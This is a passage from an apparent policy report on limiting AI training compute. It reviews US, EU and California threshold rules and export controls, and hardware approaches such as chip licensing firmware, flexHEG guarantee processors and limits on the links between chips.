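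Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds also doesn't apply to a run cap. They wanted a model's training FLOP to trigger further investigation, whereas a cap uses it to make the final decision. They also held that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, but MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the level at which the EU merely adds duties. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. People who believe that one sufficiently capable model could be catastrophic think testing after training comes too late, so they will accept a crude limit that also blocks many harmless models. Anyone who expects they could withdraw or restrict a dangerous model after testing it has much less reason to accept such a limit.

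## Have governments tried to combine the two?

No government has banned training runs above a fixed size. The United States has twice combined a run threshold and a hardware threshold in one set of rules, first to collect reports and then to control exports. President Trump's administration abandoned both sets of rules in 2025. The European Union and California impose duties on developers of large runs but do not limit hardware.

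### Reports on runs and clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the work, its measures against theft of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report the cluster's location and computing power. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train a model or build a cluster.

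The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months. BIS kept the order's threshold for training runs but narrowed its definition of a cluster. The proposal covered only clusters with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted.

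Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* sets out the two thresholds, which did not match well. A cluster at the reporting threshold, about 100,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month at 40 per cent of peak speed, but 8,000 H100s could complete the same run in a year. The owner of a cluster between those sizes could therefore train a reportable model without reporting the hardware. The government would have depended on the developer's own report, with no list of clusters to check it against. A cluster threshold a tenth as high would have closed most of that gap.

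Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, before BIS had finalized its rule. Companies' answers to the survey are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether comparing the two kinds of report ever revealed an unreported run or cluster.

### Chip allocations and controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration, went much further. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy as many American AI chips as they wanted. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost completely cut off. Most countries fell in between, and each got an allocation.

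BIS set the allocations in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed times the bits per operation. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts this to 49,901 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. A country could double its allocation through an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents needed no licence and didn't count toward the allocation. For larger orders, BIS published a running total for each country, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

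This cap was the nearest any government has come to a stock ceiling for whole countries, but it had large exceptions for approved operators, whose chips BIS counted separately. Cloud companies from the United States and the allied countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the middle group. They had to keep three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. A cloud company with three million H100-equivalents could have put 210,000 of them in one such country, four times the country's own allocation. Companies based in the middle group could also apply for approval, which would have allowed each to hold about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

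In return, operators had to meet strict security requirements. The cloud companies also had to notify the government when a customer or subsidiary trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The authorisation therefore worked as a licence for the facility, with a duty to report large training runs there.

The framework also used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for export controls on model weights. These were the first such controls that any country had imposed, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more compute than that. The controls also covered weights produced abroad on American chips. They exempted models whose developers published the weights, and the threshold would have risen automatically as those open models improved. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule,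 the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) noted that no existing model was large enough to need a licence. Developers in the United States could still train models of any size.

CSIS describes the framework's aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 FLOP. The allocations alone would not have achieved this. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 49,901 H100s would take two months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and in a year they could complete a run larger than Grok 4's. An approved company with 320,000 H100s would need nine days. Only the limit on small exempt orders was low enough to be an obstacle, since 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years. The allocations limited how many frontier models a country could train and how many users it could serve. To stop it from training one at all, the United States would have had to rely on operators'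 reports and the controls on weights.

CSIS argues that the controls' exemption for open models gave countries in the middle group a reason to publish their weights, which would have spread the models further than a licensed export. It also warns that the allocations would shrink over time, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Those 13,000 chips do the same amount of computing, however, so the allocation would have shrunk only relative to the growing clusters of countries that had no limit. The run threshold could also rise while the allocations stayed fixed until 2027, so the ratio between them could have changed without anyone deciding to change it.

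### Why the framework failed

Oracle, which sells cloud computing, called the framework the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. The rule threatened Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to exceed the 7 per cent limit. Nvidia also lobbied hard against the rule. Both companies had sales to lose, but they also argued that countries facing American limits would buy from China instead. Biden's officials replied that China couldn't yet meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone export many. CSIS agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, but expected some countries to gradually move away from American technology over the longer term.

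Allies objected to the ranking itself. The limits applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). European commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In a statement published by Lithuania's Foreign Ministry, the foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania complained of artificial divisions in the EU's single market. But the framework had supporters in both American parties. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*.

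On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither reason concerns whether the limits worked, which the department could hardly have judged before they took effect.

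A replacement took a long time. In March 2026 the department outlined a new system of tiered licences for chip exports, then dropped it just over a week later after the industry protested, as Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports. The old framework stayed on the books, unenforced, until that November.

### Run thresholds in Europe and California

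The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU can raise or lower the threshold. The Act doesn't cap the size of training runs or require a licence for large ones.

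California passed SB 53 in September 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so it avoids some of the problems with caps that cover only pre-training. It too is a disclosure law, requiring large developers above the threshold to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

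Neither law limits hardware or depends on regulators knowing where the chips are. That is probably acceptable for a reporting duty, because the companies it covers are well known and have a lot to lose by lying about a model they sell to the public. But the number of models to check will grow. Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

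### From owning chips to renting them

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import American chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Such rentals could become large. CSIS reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

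A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this opening. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres already providing this much have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Framework, including the controls on weights.

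The new threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year and complete a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in five months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Unlike the framework's allocations, the threshold is therefore low enough to keep a single site from producing a frontier model. But it applies to one data centre, or to several linked ones that operate as a whole, and does not limit the total a customer may rent from unconnected sites. Morrison Foerster considers the method for adding up linked sites one of the main points companies should raise with BIS, which is taking comments until January 2027.

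The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for such companies "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. But the rule sets no threshold for individual training runs, and the licence requirement is the same whether the customer trains a model or serves users with an existing one.

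The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. It was still a bill in April 2026, when Chatham House (2026) published a critique arguing that smuggling undermines export controls and that AI progress no longer depends on hardware as much as the controls assume. The bill would not cap chips or training runs, but it could supply location records that any stricter ceiling would need.

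The United States has begun to intervene just before or after a model's release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that on 12 June BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because there might be a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, treats the result as licensing in practice. If so, the government is licensing the release of models rather than their training, which is too late to cap the size of a training run.

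### Limited evidence about layering

| Rule | Training runs | Hardware | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations | Clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Reporting |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | Weights of closed models above 10^26 | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country, more for approved operators | Cap on chips, licence for exporting weights |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | Safety duties and reporting |
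| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | None | Disclosure and reporting |
| US remote-access rule | None | About 760 H100-equivalents for customers from embargoed countries | Licence |

These rules provide no evidence on whether a second limit catches violations that the first one misses. Finding out would require a run cap that someone had tried to break, and the only rule with a firm ceiling on chips never took effect. The Diffusion Framework does show that two thresholds in the same document don't necessarily back each other up. The allocations were meant to reduce the flow of chips that might reach China, and the controls on weights were meant to stop the theft or transfer of finished models. If the controls on weights had failed, the allocations would still have left room for frontier training.

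Both parts also rested on a single regulation, so one announcement in May 2025 suspended the chip allocations and the controls on weights together. One signature that January had likewise ended both kinds of report. When a layered design depends on one regulation, a political decision can remove both layers at once, however different they are technically.

Governments seem able to sustain hardware limits on rivals and reporting duties for their own companies. The United States has kept and extended its limits on chips for China under both presidents, and the European and Californian thresholds for training runs have outlasted the Diffusion Framework. The framework failed when it extended the hardware limits to friendly countries, with large American companies among the losers. A global ceiling would have to go further and limit the United States itself.

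### The prospects for an international limit

In September 2026, Trump rejected an AI industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models, on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. The same weekend, Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies at a BRICS summit in New Delhi. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the slowdown proposal conceded that the United States and China might be unable to agree on a limit each could verify.

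A country could in principle support both open models and a cap on the largest training runs, so Xi's offer is not a refusal to limit training. But the offer would help models spread, and China is using it to compete for influence over AI in the countries that the Diffusion Framework had put in the middle group. China would also have little reason to accept a ceiling that fixed the American lead in chips, while the November rule reduces the computing power that Chinese companies can rent.

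On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could cover much more than compute and need not limit compute at all. MIRI's draft treaty relies on both the United States and China, so it could not start unless the United States changed its position and China made a commitment.

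## Could a chip or its firmware refuse work above a permitted scale?

Existing rules on large training runs depend on developers to report those runs honestly. Some researchers want to build limits into the hardware instead, so that AI chips stop once they have done a permitted amount of work. Current chips already have many of the necessary parts, which their makers added to protect customers' data and block altered software. A limit on each chip's work would be fairly easy to add. Enforcing a cap on a training run this way is harder, because thousands of chips share the work and none has a record of the total.

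### Secure boot and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and manages its basic functions. A limit written into firmware is useless if the owner can install a different version, which secure boot is designed to prevent. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one, and the chip won't start unless the signature is valid. Old versions have valid signatures too, so chips also use rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number that can only rise and rejects any version below it.

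Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its own state, such as which firmware version it is running. Each chip signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so an overseer can confirm which chip produced a statement. But anyone who extracted a chip's private key could sign false statements that appear to come from that chip.

### How offline licensing works

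Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed offline licensing in January 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme as having three parts: a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that records the work done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in January 2024, proposed a similar scheme that would put a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip and block any chip without valid firmware or a current licence.

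Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that needs only a firmware update:

1. The owner sends the authority the identity numbers of its chips, perhaps with their location and purpose.
2. If the authority approves, it issues a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and the permitted number of clock cycles, and the authority signs it with a private key.
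3. The chip checks the signature, checks that the identity number is its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. These checks block forged licences, licences for other chips and repeated use of the same licence.
4. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work.
5. The chip subtracts cycles from the allowance as it works. At zero it stops until it has another valid licence.
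6. To renew, the owner applies again. The authority can refuse, or can first ask for attestations that the chips have used their earlier licences, so that nobody builds up a reserve.

The scheme is called offline because the chip needs no internet connection; the licence file can reach it by any route. The authority can stop the chip by not renewing its licence, since the owner can't forge a new one without the authority's key. This means the scheme needs no "stop" signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner could block such a signal before it reached the chip.

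A clock cycle is a chip's basic time step, and an H100 completes about 1.8 billion of them a second. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days of operation on an H100. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and his aim was to switch chips on or off for export control, not to measure training. The RAND team also considered metering arithmetic operations, energy and the data a chip moves to memory. The H100 already counts many of these quantities, but Nvidia designed its counters for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware.

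Short licences let an authority stop a chip within days, but owners have to renew them often. Petrie estimates that existing chips may also have only enough secure memory to record tens or hundreds of used licences. A hundred six-day licences would last less than two years, and data centre operators may want to use a chip for longer. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, unless the chip has better-protected memory.

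### A licence budget for 1,000 chips

Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s and an authority wants to keep every training run on them below 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the cap equally among the chips gives each one 10^21 FLOP, which it would use up in 29 days at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak.

Petrie's licences count cycles, though, so the authority has to convert the FLOP limit into cycles. At full speed an H100 does about 550,000 16-bit operations per cycle, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. To be safe, the authority has to assume the higher figure and license each chip for about 0.9×10^15 cycles, or six days. A developer who trains in the usual way, with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed, would have completed only a fifth of the permitted run when the chips stopped. If the authority issues five licences per chip so that this developer can finish, a violator who uses the chips at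 their full 8-bit speed could reach 5×10^24 FLOP.

Counting operations instead of cycles would remove most of that error, but renewal would still be a problem. A developer can save the half-trained model, wait for new licences and continue. Over a year the 1,000 chips could do about 1.2×10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak, enough for twelve runs at the cap or one run at twelve times the cap. The same licences would allow either. The authority could refuse all renewals, but then the chips would stand idle for eleven months of the year and couldn't even run finished models for customers.

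The safe allowance per chip also depends on how many chips work together. If 10,000 chips each have an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, they can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. If one owner has a million chips, the safe allowance falls to 10^18 FLOP per chip, which a chip running at full 8-bit speed uses up in about eight minutes. A per-chip licence is therefore a good way to disable stolen or smuggled chips but a poor way to cap a run.

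One remedy is to license a declared group of chips. The licence would list all 1,000 chips and a single total of 10^24 FLOP, and the chips would not exchange training data with any chip outside the list. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to do this with encryption. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will communicate, and an authority approves the list and supplies the keys they need to read one another's data. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computing work equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity. Limits on the number or speed of links could also help enforce the rule. A group licence still needs a total shared by the whole group and a way to recognise a saved model when someone trains it further.

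### Counting one run across many chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to meet both needs. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the 2025 reports on it by Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. In the most secure design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt or block it.

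To count a run's FLOP, each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work has contributed to the data it holds, with a FLOP figure for each. When a chip sends results to another, it sends the list too. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to it and, for chips already on its list, keeps the higher of the two figures. The figures add up to the total compute used to produce the data. A single running total would double-count work when chips pass results back and forth. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and returns it, the first chip would add the returned total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of 3,000.

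The list would be about 30 kilobytes for the 1,000 chips in the example and about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. When the sum reached 10^24 FLOP, the guarantee processors would block any further step in that run. The same chips could still be used to serve customers or train a different model.

A model that leaves the system and returns as ordinary data could start again with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor check data from outside, or making the chips wait, perhaps for three months, before accepting it. With that delay, the 1,000 chips would need about three years, instead of ten months, to bring one model to ten times the cap. Small amounts of data could enter without a check, as long as the processors kept a tally.

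The count on each chip also has to be accurate. If the overseer trusts the AI chip, the chip's own counters may be enough. Otherwise the guarantee processor can repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. They expect counting FLOP to be among the easier checks, and checking whether a safety test ran properly, for example, to be harder.

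If developers may copy a finished model to ordinary chips, they can continue to train it there without that training being counted. Petrie and colleagues think this would probably add no more ability than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they recommend setting the limit for models that may leave flexHEG hardware low enough to allow for it. A stricter rule could keep every model above a certain size on that hardware permanently.

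### Who may change the rules

A cap needs regular changes as training methods improve, so the rules on the chips must be changeable too. The power to change them could belong to the chip's owner, a single government or a group of states. Petrie and Aarne describe a voting system in which a guarantee processor accepts new rules only if a set number of approved parties, say five out of seven, sign them. Small changes, such as moving the cap within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. An update could also change who votes on later updates, so the parties would have to guard that power closely.

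Owners might decline to install a stricter rule. To prevent this, each operating licence could specify a minimum version of the rules, and a chip with an older version would stop when its current licence ran out. The licence period determines how quickly a change takes effect. If licences last three months, some chips could follow the old cap for up to three months after a vote. If training methods improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by almost half in that time. The emergency changes in MIRI's draft treaty could take effect on chips quickly enough only if licences were very short.

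Petrie and colleagues also discuss a minimum set of permissions that no authority could withdraw, such as running approved models or using small clusters. Owners could then be sure that their chips would never become completely useless. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those permissions later. If the guaranteed cluster size turned out to be too large, the chips would continue to allow it.

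### Tampering and stolen keys

An owner who has physical possession of the chips can try to disable the controls. How much protection the chips need depends on whether the owner minds being caught. A company in a country with working courts usually does, and so does a government that wants to stay in an agreement while cheating on it. CNAS argues that for such owners, tamper-evident hardware, which can't be opened without leaving permanent traces, may be enough if inspectors visit occasionally. Traces won't deter a government that has decided to break openly with an agreement. To stop it, the enclosure would have to detect the attack and permanently disable the chip before the attacker got past the controls.

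Such enclosures exist for small security devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, only four products had the highest rating under the American standard for these devices, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate what it would cost per chip. AI chips are also harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out, and technicians need to replace chips that fail. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms would interrupt training.

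Tamper resistance protects a high cap on training runs much better than a low one, because a violator has to defeat it on every chip in the run. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, while exceeding a cap of 10^24 takes only about 80. If each chip required a week of skilled work, that would be a serious obstacle to breaking the higher cap but only a nuisance to someone breaking the lower one.

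Stolen keys are more dangerous than opened chips because one theft can affect every chip. Someone with the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone with the manufacturer's could sign firmware that contains no limit. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Manufacturers could protect the firmware key in the same way, though an employee might still hide a weakness in firmware that the company then signs without knowing about it.

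Similar controls have not held up well. In 2021 Nvidia put a limiter on some graphics cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency, and miners overcame it completely in little more than a year. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that recent tests of one widely used design still find them. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and neither the graphics cards nor the processors were subject to regular inspections. But an authority would be unwise to assume that a new control will hold for years without repairs.

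### What exists and how long the rest would take

According to Nvidia documents quoted by Petrie, the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a first version of licensing firmware would take about three months to write and a sturdier one six, and that chips already sold could have it within a year. Intel's On Demand service, which charges customers to unlock features of processors they already own, shows that a chip maker can run a licensing system commercially, though Intel's customers have less reason to attack it than a government under a treaty would.

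In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms for readiness. It listed on-chip metering and built-in off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It rated as speculative a system that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start. FlexHEG researchers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but they have not built the full design.

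| Approach | What it could use | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection on chips such as the H100 | About a year (Petrie) |
| Parts added to existing servers | Programmable network cards, seals and cameras | Two to four years if the parts fit easily (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Controls built into new chips | Published designs for security circuits | One to four years to design, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips (Petrie and Aarne) |

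The estimates count from the start of serious work, so if the leading manufacturers began in December 2026, chips with built-in controls would replace chips without them at the frontier between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build in the second half of the decade.

Firmware changes need no new parts, but they do need the manufacturer's help because only it can sign them. Added hardware relies less on the chip maker and can work with several brands, which would help if countries used different chips. However, an attacker may find it easier to separate from the chip. Controls on the chip itself are the hardest to remove. One design by Petrie would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of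 an H100's area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends using existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for international ones.

Chips already in use leave a lasting gap, since about 0.5% of the world's stock in January 2026 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. Petrie proposes making the firmware update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That would probably persuade most large companies, since they want to buy more chips, but not an owner who plans to break the cap. Manufacturers also need a reason to cooperate. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

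### Back doors, sovereignty and control

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market.

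A back door is normally secret, and defenders of flexHEGs reply that their mechanism would be public. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor and the rules it runs, and let outside experts compare random samples of the finished chips with the design. A server could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would settle disagreements by majority vote. The circuits that disable a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

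This addresses concerns about hidden access better than concerns about failure. Even with a perfect design, chips everywhere would stop if a cyberattack, a political dispute or an ordinary breakdown prevented the authority from issuing licences. Longer licences would give the authority more time to recover but would also slow its response to a violation.

The American debate has so far focused on tracking chips, a more modest step. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for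 comment. Foster's account is a reason for some caution about the industry's technical objections, but it doesn't show that licensing would be feasible. The bill itself steers away from licensing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

Sovereignty is the harder objection. Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI services in a trade dispute, even if that country had broken no training rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of any technical one. Petrie and colleagues propose that several governments share the power, but the effect depends on how many have to agree. If every government had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing. If one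 signature were enough, each government could license itself and ignore the cap. A majority rule avoids both extremes, though a large country might reasonably fear being outvoted. Nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

Governments could instead use the chips only to verify what happened. The guarantee processor would produce signed records showing that no run had exceeded the cap, and other states would respond to violations politically. No foreign authority could then switch anything off, and the records could confirm compliance without revealing the model or the exact FLOP used to train it. However, the chips would no longer prevent violations. Dalrymple's original concept was meant to provide both automatic enforcement and nearly complete privacy, with no need for any authority to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not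 achieve this, because nobody could trust untested hardware without occasional inspections, and inspectors would need to know the chips' locations.

They also acknowledge that a worldwide chip-control system could be seriously abused. They argue that governments would build one only if they came to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and would then impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could make that oversight more private and divide control of it among several states. The argument is reasonable for a treaty between major powers, but weaker for a system that one country introduces alone to enforce its export controls.

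China would have particular reason to resist a system under American control. In November 2026, Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* quoted Chinese experts saying that Washington's pressure on Nvidia could speed up the move to domestic chips. The experts were discussing export controls, but a foreign licence that expires every few months would give Chinese buyers a stronger reason to switch. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the controls. Huawei already makes AI chips in China, so a licensing system that covered only American designs would leave out much of the hardware that a treaty with China is meant to limit.

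## Can limits on the links between chips cap the size of a run?

Enforcing a run cap by having each chip count its own work also requires a record of what every other chip in the run has done. Limiting the links between chips avoids this counting. If each group of chips can exchange very little data with the outside, a developer with a million chips has thousands of small computers instead of one large one. The method is useful only if permitted work needs much less traffic than a large training run, which is usually the case at present.

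### Why training needs more traffic than inference

A large training run uses many copies of the same model at once, each running on its own group of chips and processing different text. At every step, each group works out how much each weight should change. The groups then exchange and average these numbers, called gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. Because every weight has a gradient, each exchange involves about as much data as the whole model contains, and the exchanges happen every few seconds.

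Copies that serve customers have nothing to exchange with one another. A question comes in as text and an answer goes out as text.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more traffic a group of chips exchanges with the outside in training than in inference, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. A group that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs about 2.7×10^11 bytes per second, which the paper rounds down to 10^11. For inference, the paper assumes 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At two bytes per token, the group exchanges about 1.4 million bytes per second with the outside, or roughly 10^6. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. A real training step could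 take much longer than ten seconds, but even if it took ten times as long, training would still need about 10,000 times as much traffic.

Training and inference differ in their need for fast links only between groups of chips. Within a group that shares one copy of a large model, the chips exchange data constantly in both. A link limit therefore has to leave the connections inside each group fast, and the groups have to be large enough to run useful models.

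### Fixed sets

The RAND team that proposed offline licensing in 2024 also proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that communicate fast with each other and only slowly, or not at all, with chips outside the group. In the original version, the restriction is built into the chips. The H100 already has the fast links needed within a group, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no chip yet restricts outside traffic. That paper rates the chip-level version as speculative and limits in external network equipment as achievable in the near term.

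Scher and Thiergart worked out an external version that would also suit chips already in use. Each group of chips would connect to the outside through a device with a physical switch between normal data-centre speed and a very low speed. Inspectors could check the switch with visits and cameras, without needing to see the owner's code, data or weights. In 2024, they thought this could be ready in less than two years. However, an owner who left an agreement could replace the equipment quickly, whereas a limit built into the chips would be harder to undo.

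The largest run that remains practical depends on each group's speed, memory and outside bandwidth. Speed matters because a group can always train a model alone, however limited its outside links are. The table gives the time one isolated group would need to reach various run caps. The H100 figures assume 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed. The figures for a rack of 72 GB200s assume 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, as in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by a company that develops verification technology.

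| Isolated group | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 128 H100s | 7.5 months | 6 years | 60 years | 600 years |
| 72 GB200s | 6 weeks | 13 months | 11 years | 110 years |

With a run cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, any of these groups would be too slow to be a threat by itself. With MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, only the smallest would be too slow. But a server with eight H100s can't hold Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta published in 2024, at 16-bit precision. Link limits alone could not give a government both a very low run cap and convenient access to large models.

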